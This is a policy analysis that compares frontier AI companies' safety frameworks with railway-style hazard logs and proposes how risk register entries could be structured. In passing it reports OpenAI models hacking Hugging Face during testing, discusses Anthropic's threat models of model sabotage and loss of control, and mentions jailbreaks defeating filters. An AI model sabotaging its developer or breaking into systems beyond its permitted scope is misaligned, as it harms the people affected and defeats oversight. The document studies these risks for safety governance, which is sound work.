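The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* consists mainly of rules. Under it, OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. OpenAI sets the categories and thresholds for the whole company, then tests each in-scope model against them before deployment.

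OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the potential harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible to achieve with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A safety engineer would object to the measurement criterion in particular, since hazards go into a log whether or not anyone can measure them yet. OpenAI keeps a separate class for less mature risks.

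The framework's main table closely resembles a register because it matches each threshold to a harm and to safeguards, but its rows describe levels that a model might reach. Readers have to check documents about a particular model to find out whether it has reached one.

OpenAI also sets out responsibility by level. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, its leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's structure is the kind the EU Code calls for, but it does not assign an owner to each risk.

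A model can reach the Critical threshold in OpenAI's cyber category by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In 2025 OpenAI had not decided which safeguards would be enough at that level, so it committed to halting further development until it had.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many other Astra and cyber projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release.

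A hazard log would have recorded in one place when OpenAI reached each conclusion, what it halted, and what evidence allowed the work to restart. Outsiders have to piece this together from a framework, company posts and press reports, and cannot easily tell whether the pauses amounted to the halt OpenAI had committed to.

Some risks appear in other documents. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our preparedness framework* explains that the company would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This may work well, but someone who relied on the framework as a risk register would not find persuasion there.

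OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but no new version appears to be public yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post from OpenAI, arranges safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

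It is less clear who maintains the threat models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Other industries commonly build safety cases on hazard logs.

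The proposal would cover the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened. But OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalise the practice. It also doubts that safety cases can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

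Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of risk than the other two. In late 2025 it covered cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also covered "instrumental reasoning", which Google treats as part of the risk that people lose control of a model.

Google revised its thresholds in September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that Google added tracked tiers below its red lines for CBRN weapons and misalignment. He also reports that Google raised the required security for three kinds of capability to level 2+, probably on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights.

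The lower tiers could make the framework more useful as a record. If the framework has only a red line, a model that has nearly reached it looks the same as one that is far from it. An intermediate tier lets the company record that a risk is growing while there is still time to prepare safeguards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Risk Report | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
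| Risks | Sabotage, automated research, known and new chemical or biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Assesses | The company's models together | Each model against common thresholds | Each model against common thresholds |
| Latest change | Policy revised in May 2026 | Rewrite under way since August 2026 | New tiers in September 2026 |
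| Ratings of current risk | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's four threat models do not include cyberattack, although the EU Code requires signatories to consider it. The company may well track it elsewhere, since it uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

Even where companies list the same risk, their thresholds are hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, but Anthropic measures progress in capabilities while OpenAI measures calendar time. A model could pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's, and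 regulators could not compare the two results directly.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic.

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

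They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, partly because its framework used discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The large gap in governance scores suggests that many companies could improve by copying their competitors. In analysis, even the best practices score poorly, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

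Several findings concern things that a register would contain. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Meta did best on describing scenarios. One of its entries is recognisably the start of a hazard log entry. It sets out a harmful outcome (the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network), a scenario that leads to it, and the abilities a model would need.

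Cohere had the lowest overall score, but unlike most companies, it explained why it left out some risks. It excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them too immature. In a hazard log, this explanation would stay with the cancelled entry so that someone could reopen the entry when the research improved.

Risk ownership was also weak. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say, or a veto, on steps such as pausing development. An executive risk officer would not own each risk, but without even that role it is hard for an outsider to know whom to ask about an entry.

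The scores measure what companies promise in public, which can differ from what they do. For example, xAI, the developer of Grok, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, omitted these thresholds. Conversely, a company with careful internal records but a short public framework would score badly.

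The scores also warrant caution because the criteria come from SaferAI's own proposal and give a company credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check them.

Low scores may also be partly a rational response to legal risk. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the fines could discourage the detail that would make frameworks useful as records. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that accountability requires this.

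The study is already out of date for some of the most important companies. Google has added its new tiers, OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that the study scored, version 2.2, in February 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic would score higher today, because it now commits to regular Risk Reports but no longer promises to reduce absolute risk regardless of what competitors do. The study scores only frameworks, so the promise to publish Risk Reports could earn credit, but the reports themselves would not.

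## What should count as one entry?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list different numbers of risks, but the numbers are not comparable because the companies count different things. Anthropic's four threat models describe how a harm could happen, whereas OpenAI's three categories are areas in which a model could become dangerously capable. Anyone starting a register for a general-purpose model has to decide first what to count.

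Railway engineers can mostly decide what counts as one entry by looking at the train's equipment. Each door on the Sheffield train had a lock, and "unlocked while the train moves" was one condition of one piece of equipment. A general-purpose model does not divide into parts this way, because the same weights that help a student fix a program can help a criminal break into a water company.

Ziosi and colleagues explain the standard terms for the steps from a system to a harm. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. An event is something that happens, and consequences are what follows from it. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to break into a water company's controls and a town loses its supply. The model's skill at finding software flaws is a risk source, the break-in is an event, and the loss of water is a consequence. A register could have an entry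 for any one of these, or for the whole chain.

People can count a useful entry without double-counting it, assign it to an owner, test it, and eventually close it. None of the obvious candidates does well on all four criteria.

### Domains, capabilities, versions and scenarios

A domain of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, is the easiest unit to explain to a company's board. There are only a few domains, and one senior manager can answer for each. But no single test covers a domain, and a company could never close an entry for "cyberattacks". Domains also overlap. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, the incident was a cyberattack and arguably also a loss of control. A company that filed it under both headings would have two records of one event.

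A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as misleading its users. Both are easier to test than a domain. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks focus on capabilities and propensities and pay less systematic attention to the tools a model can access and the setting where people use it.

Capabilities are harder to match to harms because one capability can contribute to several risks. Programming skill, for example, could help a thief write malicious software and could also help a model tamper with its developer's code. One risk can also depend on several capabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the risk from a single capability may be too low to cause concern until the model has another one as well. A list that judges each capability separately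 would miss this. Developers also can't usually close a capability's entry by removing the capability, because customers pay for it. They can show that one version falls below a threshold, but the next version may not.

One risk usually spans several model versions, so one entry per version would not give one entry per risk, although versions are easy to count and each can have an owner. In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, "model" in risk assessment generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those that many people use. A developer can close a version's entry by withdrawing that version, unless people have already downloaded the weights.

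A risk scenario describes a path to harm. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI define a misuse scenario by its actor (who attacks), target (whom they attack) and vector (how they attack). They take the categories from existing lists where they can, such as a five-level scale of attackers that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Changing any of the three counts as a separate entry. People can also test a scenario by splitting it into steps and matching each step to a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The rule suits misuse best, since there may be no outside attacker to name if a model causes harm by itself.

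### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, focuses on whoever or whatever is supposed to keep a system safe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes it in four stages, which the Desborough incident can illustrate:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a passenger's death, and the hazard is a train moving with a door open.
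2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information they get back. The driver controls the brake, and his cab lights tell him about faults.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. The driver could override the automatic brake while a door is open.
4. Work out why that might happen. The lights might not make clear what has gone wrong.

The entry would be the unsafe control action from stage three. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) breaks such an action into five parts: the controller, the action, how it goes wrong (for example, someone takes it, fails to take it or takes it at the wrong time), the context, and the resulting hazard. At Desborough these were the driver, the brake override, his use of it, the open door, and a train running with a gap in its side. This format makes it hard to write a vague entry.

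*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI. For one hazard, it requires safeguards and oversight to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover. An entry under this hazard might read "a release manager approves a more capable version while the safeguards are still set for the old one". Testing the model would not reveal this problem, and it does not belong to any one domain of harm.

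*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives another reason to include such entries: a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. The paper suggests that actions with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to deal with, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them.

Each STPA entry names a controller, which is useful because the controller is often the natural owner. If the controller is a program or an AI agent, a person still has to answer for it. The number of entries depends on how much detail the analyst puts in the control structure diagram, so two analysts could get different totals for the same company. The diagram is also hard to draw for a developer that doesn't know most of the people who build on its model.

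| Unit | Countable without overlap? | Can have an owner? | Testable? | Can close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of harm | Partly; domains run into each other | Yes, a senior manager | Only in smaller pieces | Practically never |
| Capability or propensity | No; one can feed many harms | Yes, often a testing team | Yes | Only for a given version |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for many risks at once | On withdrawal, unless the weights are public |
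| Risk scenario | Mostly, with fixed dimensions | Yes | Yes, step by step | Yes, under stated conditions |
| Unsafe control action | Mostly, within one diagram | Yes, often the controller | Often | Yes, if the constraint holds |

Scenarios and unsafe control actions work best as entries. Scenarios suit attacks from outside, while unsafe control actions suit mistakes inside the developer's organisation. A register could reasonably contain both, with domains as headings and versions and capabilities as fields within each entry.

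### The Code's layers

The EU Code also combines several kinds of unit. Under Measure 2.1, a company first compiles a list of risks that could be systemic, based on five types that the Code describes as "distinct but in some cases overlapping": risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples to draw on, including major accidents, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power.

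The company then checks each risk on its list against the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers other characteristics, such as how quickly the harm could occur and whether anyone could reverse it. For the causes, Appendix 1 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and a group of 13 affordances (what a model has access to) and other factors. This last group includes the level of human oversight, the number of users and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. The company keeps the risks it identifies as systemic.

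Four specified risks go on the list whatever this analysis shows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Measure 2.2 then requires the company to develop scenarios for each risk it has identified, but specifies only that their number and level of detail be appropriate.

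For example, a campaign that uses a model to sway an election threatens fundamental rights and society as a whole, two of the five types, but it would probably count as one specified risk, harmful manipulation. The model's ability to persuade and its number of users are two sources of the risk. The scenario would describe who runs the campaign, which voters they target and how the model helps.

Risk types help people search for risks, sources help explain them, and scenarios support the analysis. Signatories make one decision for each identified risk, because Measure 4.1 requires them to determine whether each one is acceptable. A signatory would therefore make a single decision about cyberattacks whether it had one scenario or fifty.

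The number of scenarios a company lists can affect whether a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk. It counts only if the company foresees no materially different scenario for it than for an earlier reference model. A company that wrote only "a group attacks infrastructure" would meet this condition more easily than one with twelve detailed scenarios. The Code limits this effect by also requiring that the new model score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

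### How Anthropic chooses and divides threat models

Anthropic deliberately keeps its list short. In an appendix to its February 2026 report, Anthropic argues that extra attention to a few risks will produce more robust safeguards, some of which may help against other risks too. It sets these criteria for a priority threat model:

- The potential damage and its likelihood are both high.
- AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and conditions already create.
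- The threat survives comparison with history, so a kind of attack that has been rare or less damaging ranks lower unless AI is likely to change the pattern.
- Other factors also count, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to notice early warnings and respond in time.

For the damage criterion, Anthropic refers to expected damages, the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its size. It says it sometimes makes rough estimates and sometimes reasons informally. The appendix gives no figures, so outsiders can't check how close any excluded risk came to inclusion.

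These criteria rank risks but do not define where one risk ends and another begins. They also leave many risks outside the report. Anthropic studies cyber misuse, child safety, self-harm and effects on jobs in separate research programmes. Concentrating effort this way is defensible, but a safety engineer would probably keep the lower-ranked risks in the same log, because the ranking could change with the next model.

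Anthropic describes its eight sabotage pathways as "sufficiently representative" rather than exhaustive, meaning that a strong case against each one would provide reasonably high assurance overall. Each pathway ends in an intermediate outcome that could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to involve one of these outcomes or a similar one that the same mitigating factors address. A railway log does much the same when it has an entry for an unlocked door, since many different accidents would first require one.

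Anthropic rates each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. Testers would probably have seen signs of frequent misbehaviour, and a model with limited skills would probably make a visible mistake when attempting very difficult actions. General findings about the model are less reassuring for pathways that need neither, so Anthropic considers pathway-specific monitoring more necessary for them.

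This suggests splitting an entry where the evidence or the safeguards differ. But the eight pathways also share evidence. Anthropic counts the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals as a moderate or strong mitigating factor in all eight. If that finding were wrong, every pathway would become riskier, so closing eight entries would not provide eight independent reasons for confidence.

### Why a catalogue is not yet a register

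A company can begin its search with an existing list, such as MIT's AI Risk Repository, which collects risks described in other documents. According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), researchers extracted 1,725 potential risks and classified 1,480 of them by who or what causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and when it occurs. Another 136 descriptions contained too little information to classify. The researchers discarded 87 more because they did not fit the definition of a risk or, like "damage to political and economic institutions", were too broad. More than one in ten of the extracted risks were too vague or badly defined to classify even in this simple way.

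Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, offer a shorter list from the University of California, Berkeley. It has six factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic:

- correlated bias and discrimination
- damage to social trust or democratic processes
- correlated robustness failures
- high-impact misuse, such as cyber or biological weapons
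- harmful manipulation or deception of people
- loss of understanding and control of a system

The risk of correlated failures is easy to overlook when a company writes entries one product at a time. If a thousand products run on one model, a single flaw can make all of them fail in the same way. Each failure might look minor in its own product's register, and only the model's developer may be able to see the total.

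Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their topics overlap, partly because the guidance returns to the same issues in more depth at later stages. Covering an issue twice is acceptable in a checklist and may even help, but in a register it would give the same risk two owners and perhaps lead to two different decisions about it.

A catalogue also describes AI in general, so it can't show whether a particular model has a listed problem, which safeguards apply or what the developer has decided. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that taxonomies based on little data can seem more complete than they are. They see a similar weakness in databases of AI incidents, many of which rely on voluntary reports and may favour incidents that attracted public attention.

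A company could start from a catalogue by asking, for each item, whether it could happen with the company's own models, who would be involved and how. It would then write one or more entries for the item or record why it has none. For "cyber weapons" on the Berkeley list, the company would next need to decide how many entries to create.

### One risk, or 144 lines

Suppose a developer wants to record the risk that its models help people carry out cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the register has one entry per domain, this risk is a single entry. But the developer distinguishes three kinds of actor (amateurs, criminal groups and state-backed teams) and four kinds of target (electricity, water, transport and hospitals). It also has four model versions in use, and customers can reach each one by three routes: the developer's own app, a direct connection for other companies' software, and a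 cloud provider.

| Detail | Calculation | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 1 | 1 |
| Kinds of actor and target | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Model versions | 12 × 4 | 48 |
| Access routes | 48 × 3 | 144 |

The most detailed list is precise but takes a lot of work to maintain. A new test result for one version affects 36 lines, and a new way around the safeguards on one access route affects 48. Releasing a fifth version adds 36 lines, most of them nearly identical to existing ones. Staff would probably copy text from line to line, along with any errors in it.

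Real attempts to list scenarios show the same growth. Murray and colleagues calculate that their example categories for actors, targets and vectors give 560 combinations, which matches five levels of attacker multiplied by the 16 sectors on the US infrastructure list and seven kinds of attack.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) show one way to shorten such a list. They put the infrastructure sectors into four groups, favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a real difference, which left nine. Two of the nine involve attackers of the same level sabotaging infrastructure, one at a small facility and the other at a large one. Comparing the two lets them examine whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended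 targets.

One scenario they considered unrealistic was hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do it. In the 144-line example, leaving out amateurs would remove four scenarios and 48 lines. This makes sense for a study that has to choose what to model, but it would be risky in a register, because a capable model might be what lets an amateur succeed. Following the ASEMS rule against deleting entries, the developer could close the four scenarios with the reason "beyond amateurs' ability, even with current models" and review them with each new version.

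Splitting an attack into more steps can make risk estimates better or worse. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that small steps are easier to estimate and to match to benchmarks. But a detailed path leaves out other ways the attack could succeed, which an expert might have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that their combined estimates do not describe any attack that could really happen. The researchers therefore avoid splitting a step when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than making one overall estimate, which is often the case when data exist on the outcome but not on how it came about.

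The most practical arrangement in this example is probably 12 scenario entries, linked to one record for each of the four versions and three access routes. That makes 19 records, and the developer enters each test result or safeguard only once. A combination of these would get its own line only if it differed in some way, for example if an older version lacked a filter on one cloud service. Anthropic made a similar exception for Claude Sonnet 4, which has lighter protections.

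### Adding up entries that overlap

Measure 4.1 of the Code also covers the overall systemic risk, and leaves the company to explain how it decides whether that risk is acceptable. Adding up the risks of individual entries gives the overall risk only under certain conditions.

Within one scenario, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose that without AI, 50 groups each try twice a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected result is one success and $10 million in damage a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to three each, and the success rate to 2%, the expected result is 3.6 successes and $36 million in damage a year, an increase of $26 million.

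Experts give a range for each factor because nobody knows the exact values. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage each time, which produces a distribution of possible totals for the scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyber study to make decisions yet.

Expected damage can be added across scenarios, even ones that tend to happen together, as long as no damage is counted twice. Probabilities are harder to combine. If each of the 12 scenarios has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 11.4% if they are independent, 1% if they always happen together, and 12% if no two can happen in the same year. Calculating an overall probability therefore requires information about how the entries are related, which a simple list does not contain.

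The 144-line version makes mistakes more likely. If someone copies each scenario's 1% onto all 12 of its lines, the lines add up to 144%, which is impossible as a probability. The 1% should instead be divided among the versions and routes that an attacker might use. Even then, blocking one route would usually reduce the risk by less than the share assigned to it, because some attackers would switch to another.

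A single jailbreak that worked on every version could enable attacks on electricity, water, transport and hospitals in the same month. The expected damage would be the same as if the attacks were unrelated, but a catastrophic year would be more likely, and a regulator may care most about that. A register could show this risk by linking every entry that depends on the same safeguard.

Risks in different domains can overlap. Suppose a company estimates a 3% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack and a 2% chance of losing control of a model, and both estimates include a 1% chance of the same event, an uncontrolled model that attacks a network. The chance of at least one is then 4%, but adding the two entries gives 5%. The simplest fix is to record the shared event in one entry and put a cross-reference in the other.

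Anthropic's threat models overlap in this way. Sabotage matters mainly because it could make other catastrophes more likely, so some of its harm could also belong to the threat model on automated research. Anyone adding the two would have to know whether the automated research estimate already included cases that began with sabotage. Anthropic avoids the problem by rating the threat models separately and not calculating a total. It cautions, alongside these ratings, that the pace at which AI speeds up its own development is difficult to analyse.

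Adding risks also requires a common unit of harm. Murray and colleagues' cyber study expresses all harm in dollars for simplicity, although attacks on infrastructure can kill people. Using dollars would be harder to justify for an overall systemic risk that includes deaths, manipulated elections and lost privacy. The study also covers only nine scenarios, so even a perfect sum of them would leave out the damage from other attacks.

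## What should each entry contain?

Once a developer has decided that an entry covers one scenario, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a water company, it has to choose which facts to record. The most explicit published proposal for frontier AI comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' frameworks. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend a single register that the company keeps up to date and all its employees can use. For each risk, they suggest recording:

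- the risk owner, meaning the person in the company responsible for managing the risk
- the inherent and residual risk level of the riskiest model
- key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk, such as a score on a hacking test
- the status of the safeguards, with key control indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for how well the safeguards work
- the mapping between the two, which shows what control level the company must reach at each risk level and what residual risk it then expects
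- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources

An entry should identify the model that is riskiest after safeguards, even if it also lists the most capable one, because the remaining danger matters most. The riskiest model before safeguards may not be the riskiest after them. For example, a developer's newest model might carry a 10% chance of a serious incident each year before safeguards and 1% after them, while an older model with lighter protections carries 4% and 2%.

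Campos and colleagues recommend that the risk owner be a senior manager. They keep this role separate from the chief risk officer, who runs the risk management process and challenges the owners but makes no risk decisions. Otherwise, they argue, deadlines and performance targets could outweigh safety.

### How a tolerance leads to two thresholds

The indicators depend on a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a limit on the probability of a described event, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

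The developer then sets two thresholds. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

Suppose a model at a certain capability would create a 10% chance of a major attack each year if criminals could use it freely, and the tolerance is 1%. Safeguards then have to cut the risk tenfold. If the best available safeguards cut it only fivefold, the developer has to stop at a less capable model with an inherent risk of 5%. If the developer releases the more capable model anyway, the remaining risk is 2%, so the developer has in effect accepted a 2% tolerance, even if nobody recorded it.

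Campos and colleagues expect the second case to be common. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer can often change only how capable its models are. If it cannot meet a control threshold, they say, it must pause development until it can.

They give an explicitly fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 on RAND's scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. This is the right form for a register entry because it includes the test, the required protection and the risk that should remain.

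However, RAND's scale covers theft of the model's weights, and a criminal with an ordinary customer account can misuse the model without stealing them. A real entry would need a second control threshold, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. The framework allows for this, since it lists separate indicators for protecting the weights, for preventing misuse after release, and for evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm by itself.

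METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, comes closer to a full set of controls. Its cyber tier begins when a model has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier requires level 3 security before a developer builds such a model, and customer identity checks, monitoring and filters before release. But the template gives no probability or amount of damage for the tier, and METR warns that the listed safeguards may not be sufficient. A developer that copied the template into a register would have two thresholds and no stated risk tolerance to check them against.

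### Benchmarks that run out

The 60% threshold would have lasted less than a year. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from later that year, about 60%. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Those last figures cover 35 of the 40 tasks, and the test set-ups differ, but the upward trend is clear enough.

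Once models reach 100% on a benchmark, their scores can no longer show that the risk is rising. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks. A register based on those benchmarks could have shown the two models as nearly equal.

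A threshold in hours of expert work, like METR's, should last longer because the scale has no fixed maximum, but forecasts on that scale can still go wrong quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Such errors matter for the action plan because Campos and colleagues want developers to predict which thresholds a model will cross and prepare the safeguards before training it.

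### What a hazard log has that the proposal lacks

The door entry from the Sheffield train had fields for causes, evidence and status, and railway practice also calls for assumptions, dates and a history of changes. The SaferAI list includes few of these.

| Missing field | Nearest equivalent in the SaferAI register | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | None | Staff fix one way the harm could happen and overlook the others |
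| Assumptions of use | None | A customer breaks a condition that nobody wrote down |
| Evidence references | Effectiveness of safeguards, with no link to a test | A reader has to take the rating on trust |
| Model versions | "Riskiest model" | Staff apply an old result to a new version |
| Dates | Deadlines in the action plan | A two-year-old test looks current |
| Review triggers | Indicator thresholds | A change in how people use the model leads to no review |
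| Status | Status of the safeguards only | Nobody can tell a closed risk from a neglected one |

Campos and colleagues present the list as a suggestion, and their framework requires some of this information elsewhere. Under the framework, developers should document their risk scenarios, the experts they consulted, their test methods and their reasons for excluding any known risk. They should also repeat tests after fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. Without links from the register to these documents, a reader can't tell which test supports which rating, and adding the links would take little work.

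The SaferAI register is better than a railway log in one respect, because it sets out in advance what must happen at each capability level. The usual fields of a hazard log contain nothing quite like this. Such a mapping is useful because a developer can expect its next model to be better at hacking, whereas a train door does not usually become more dangerous by design.

### A complete entry, invented for illustration

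The entry below combines both sets of fields. The company, the numbers, the dates and the document references are all fictional.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | CY-05: criminal group shuts down a water company |
| Scenario | The group uses the model to find a flaw in the company's network, reaches the pump controls, cuts off the supply and demands a ransom |
| Hazard | The model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help |
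| Causes | A jailbreak defeats the filters; criminals take over a trusted customer's account; someone steals the weights |
| Versions and access | Versions 3.1 and 3.2, through the developer's app, a direct connection for other companies' software, and one cloud provider |
| Riskiest case | Version 3.2 through the cloud provider, which still runs an older filter |
| Assumptions of use | The cloud provider checks business customers' identities and reports suspected abuse within 24 hours |
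| Tolerance | 0.1% chance a year of at least $500 million in damage, out of 1% for all cyberattacks; set on 15 January 2026, before testing |
| Inherent risk | 0.8% a year (experts' range 0.1% to 4%) |
| Residual risk | 0.2% a year with the cloud route open; 0.08% with it suspended (experts' range 0.01% to 0.5%) |
| Key risk indicator | Longest hacking task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes half the time: 9 for version 3.1, 10 for version 3.2; threshold 8 |
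| Key control indicators | Share of testers' jailbreak attempts that succeed: 0.4% on the app and direct connection, 3% on the cloud route; maximum 0.5%. Security of the weights: level 3, as required |
| Mapping | From 8 hours: level 3 security and at most 0.5% jailbreak success on every open route, for an expected residual risk below 0.1%. From 16 hours: no release, because the company has no safeguards it considers adequate |
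| Evidence | Hacking tests T-114 (2 March 2026); jailbreak tests J-31 (5 March); expert estimates E-09 (9 March); security audit A-07 (20 January) |
| Owners | Risk: head of cyber safety. Filters: head of safeguards. Identity checks: a named manager at the cloud provider, who accepted the task on 11 March |
| Action plan | Install the new filter on the cloud route by 30 April, then repeat the jailbreak tests |
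| Status | Resolved (action agreed but not finished) |
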